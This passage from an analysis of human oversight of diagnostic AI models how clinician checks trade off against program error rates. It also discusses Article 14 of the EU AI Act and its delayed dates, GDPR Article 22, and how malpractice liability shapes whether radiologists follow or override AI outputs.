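The main reply to Green is that an approval process examines a system in general, while only someone looking at an individual case can notice that something has gone wrong in it. The Allegheny tool might well have passed the kind of review Green proposes, because the fault lay in the live data. De-Arteaga and colleagues use this example to warn against full automation. A routine comparison of live data with stored records could also have caught the glitch, but an agency can only design such a test for a fault it has anticipated.

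Much of the evidence that Green cites concerns algorithms working as designed, and the Allegheny study concerns a fault. A simple calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose a program is wrong on a share e of cases. A clinician corrects a share c of its errors but also overturns a share w of its right answers. If all errors are equally bad, checking helps only when

e · c > (1 − e) · w

If the program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a clinician does more good than harm only if the share of its errors they correct is more than 19 times the share of its right answers they overturn. A clinician who corrects 60 per cent of the errors therefore does net harm by overturning more than about 3 per cent of the right answers. But if a fault raises the program's error rate to 30 per cent, the same clinician can overturn up to about 26 per cent of the right answers and still do more good than harm.

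A human check can therefore slightly reduce accuracy when the program is working normally and still prevent many errors when it has a fault. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur, how long they last, and whether the clinician is still paying attention when one happens, which is doubtful after months in which the program has almost always been right.

### Human oversight in European law

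Banerjee and colleagues say that legal frameworks increasingly require a person to stay in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is less strict. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Except for some biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm each output. It therefore doesn't seem to rule out a program like ChestLink, which reports some X-rays on its own, if staff can monitor it and intervene.

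These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them with an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The National Law Review counts medical devices among the embedded systems, so most diagnostic programs will probably fall under the later date.

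Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Telling a patient that they need no further tests could be such a decision. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but the rules are tighter for health data. A hospital that lets a program clear patients would probably need their explicit consent or a specific law that serves a substantial public interest.

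Having a doctor sign the result does not necessarily avoid Article 22. Green reports that European and British regulators have said human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too routinely. But when a program is very accurate, a radiologist who agrees with it 98 per cent of the time may be reading every image carefully or not reading them at all, so the agreement rate alone cannot show whether the review is meaningful. A hospital could get better evidence by having radiologists record their own reading of some images before they see the program's output.

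### Who is liable

Negligence law is easiest to apply when a doctor has made the decision. In the United States, physicians are generally liable for negligence even when AI is involved, while AI makers have limited exposure and hospitals may share the risk, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). If a program clears a patient without a doctor reviewing the scan and misses a tumour, no doctor has misread the image, so the patient would probably have to argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the program, or that the program was defective.

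The second route should become easier in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the patient to prove negligence. But the patient must still show a defect, and one missed tumour may not be enough if the program misses no more tumours than its maker said it would. Separation could therefore leave an injured patient with nobody to hold liable. That can also happen without AI, because a radiologist may miss a tumour without being negligent.

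When a clinician sees the program's recommendation, the legal risk depends mainly on whether the treatment they choose is standard care. HealthExec summarises an analysis by the law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues, which can be set out as follows:

| The program recommends | The clinician | Legal risk if the treatment harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Low |
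| Standard care | Overrides it with non-standard care | High |
| Non-standard care | Follows it | High |
| Non-standard care | Overrides it with standard care | Low |

Clinicians are legally safest when the program confirms what they would have done anyway. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the researchers' concern that this encourages physicians to minimise the value of AI, because a program that outperforms a physician must sometimes recommend something different. The law therefore gives doctors a reason for automation neglect when a program suggests an unusual treatment.

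In radiology, by contrast, the risk of liability can give clinicians a reason to follow AI even when their own evidence is better. AJMC reports that people may see a radiologist as more liable for rejecting an AI finding of a haemorrhage or cancer that turns out to be right, while jurors may be more forgiving if the AI also missed the problem or raised a false alarm. A radiologist who doubts an alert can reduce this risk by ordering another scan, but if the alert is false, the patient has been scanned unnecessarily.

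A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) argues that courts are unlikely to accept an AI's wrong advice as a defence if the clinician did not exercise independent judgement. It predicts that clinicians will have to document whether they questioned or confirmed the output, and why. An earlier article in Physicians Practice reports that some surgeons want manufacturers to share liability when a clinician has properly followed a program's output.

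Green's worry about blame applies here, because a hospital decides how many images a radiologist must read in an hour, and a manufacturer may decide which findings a program leaves out. Holding the radiologist liable gives the hospital and the manufacturer little reason to make the check workable. It may not make the radiologist more accurate either, since in Liu and Wu's study, physicians told that they bore full responsibility did no better than those told nothing. A fairer rule would assign liability according to who could have prevented the error. The clinician would be liable for ignoring evidence they had, the hospital for the routing rule and the time it allowed, and the manufacturer for faults that neither the clinician nor the hospital could have seen.
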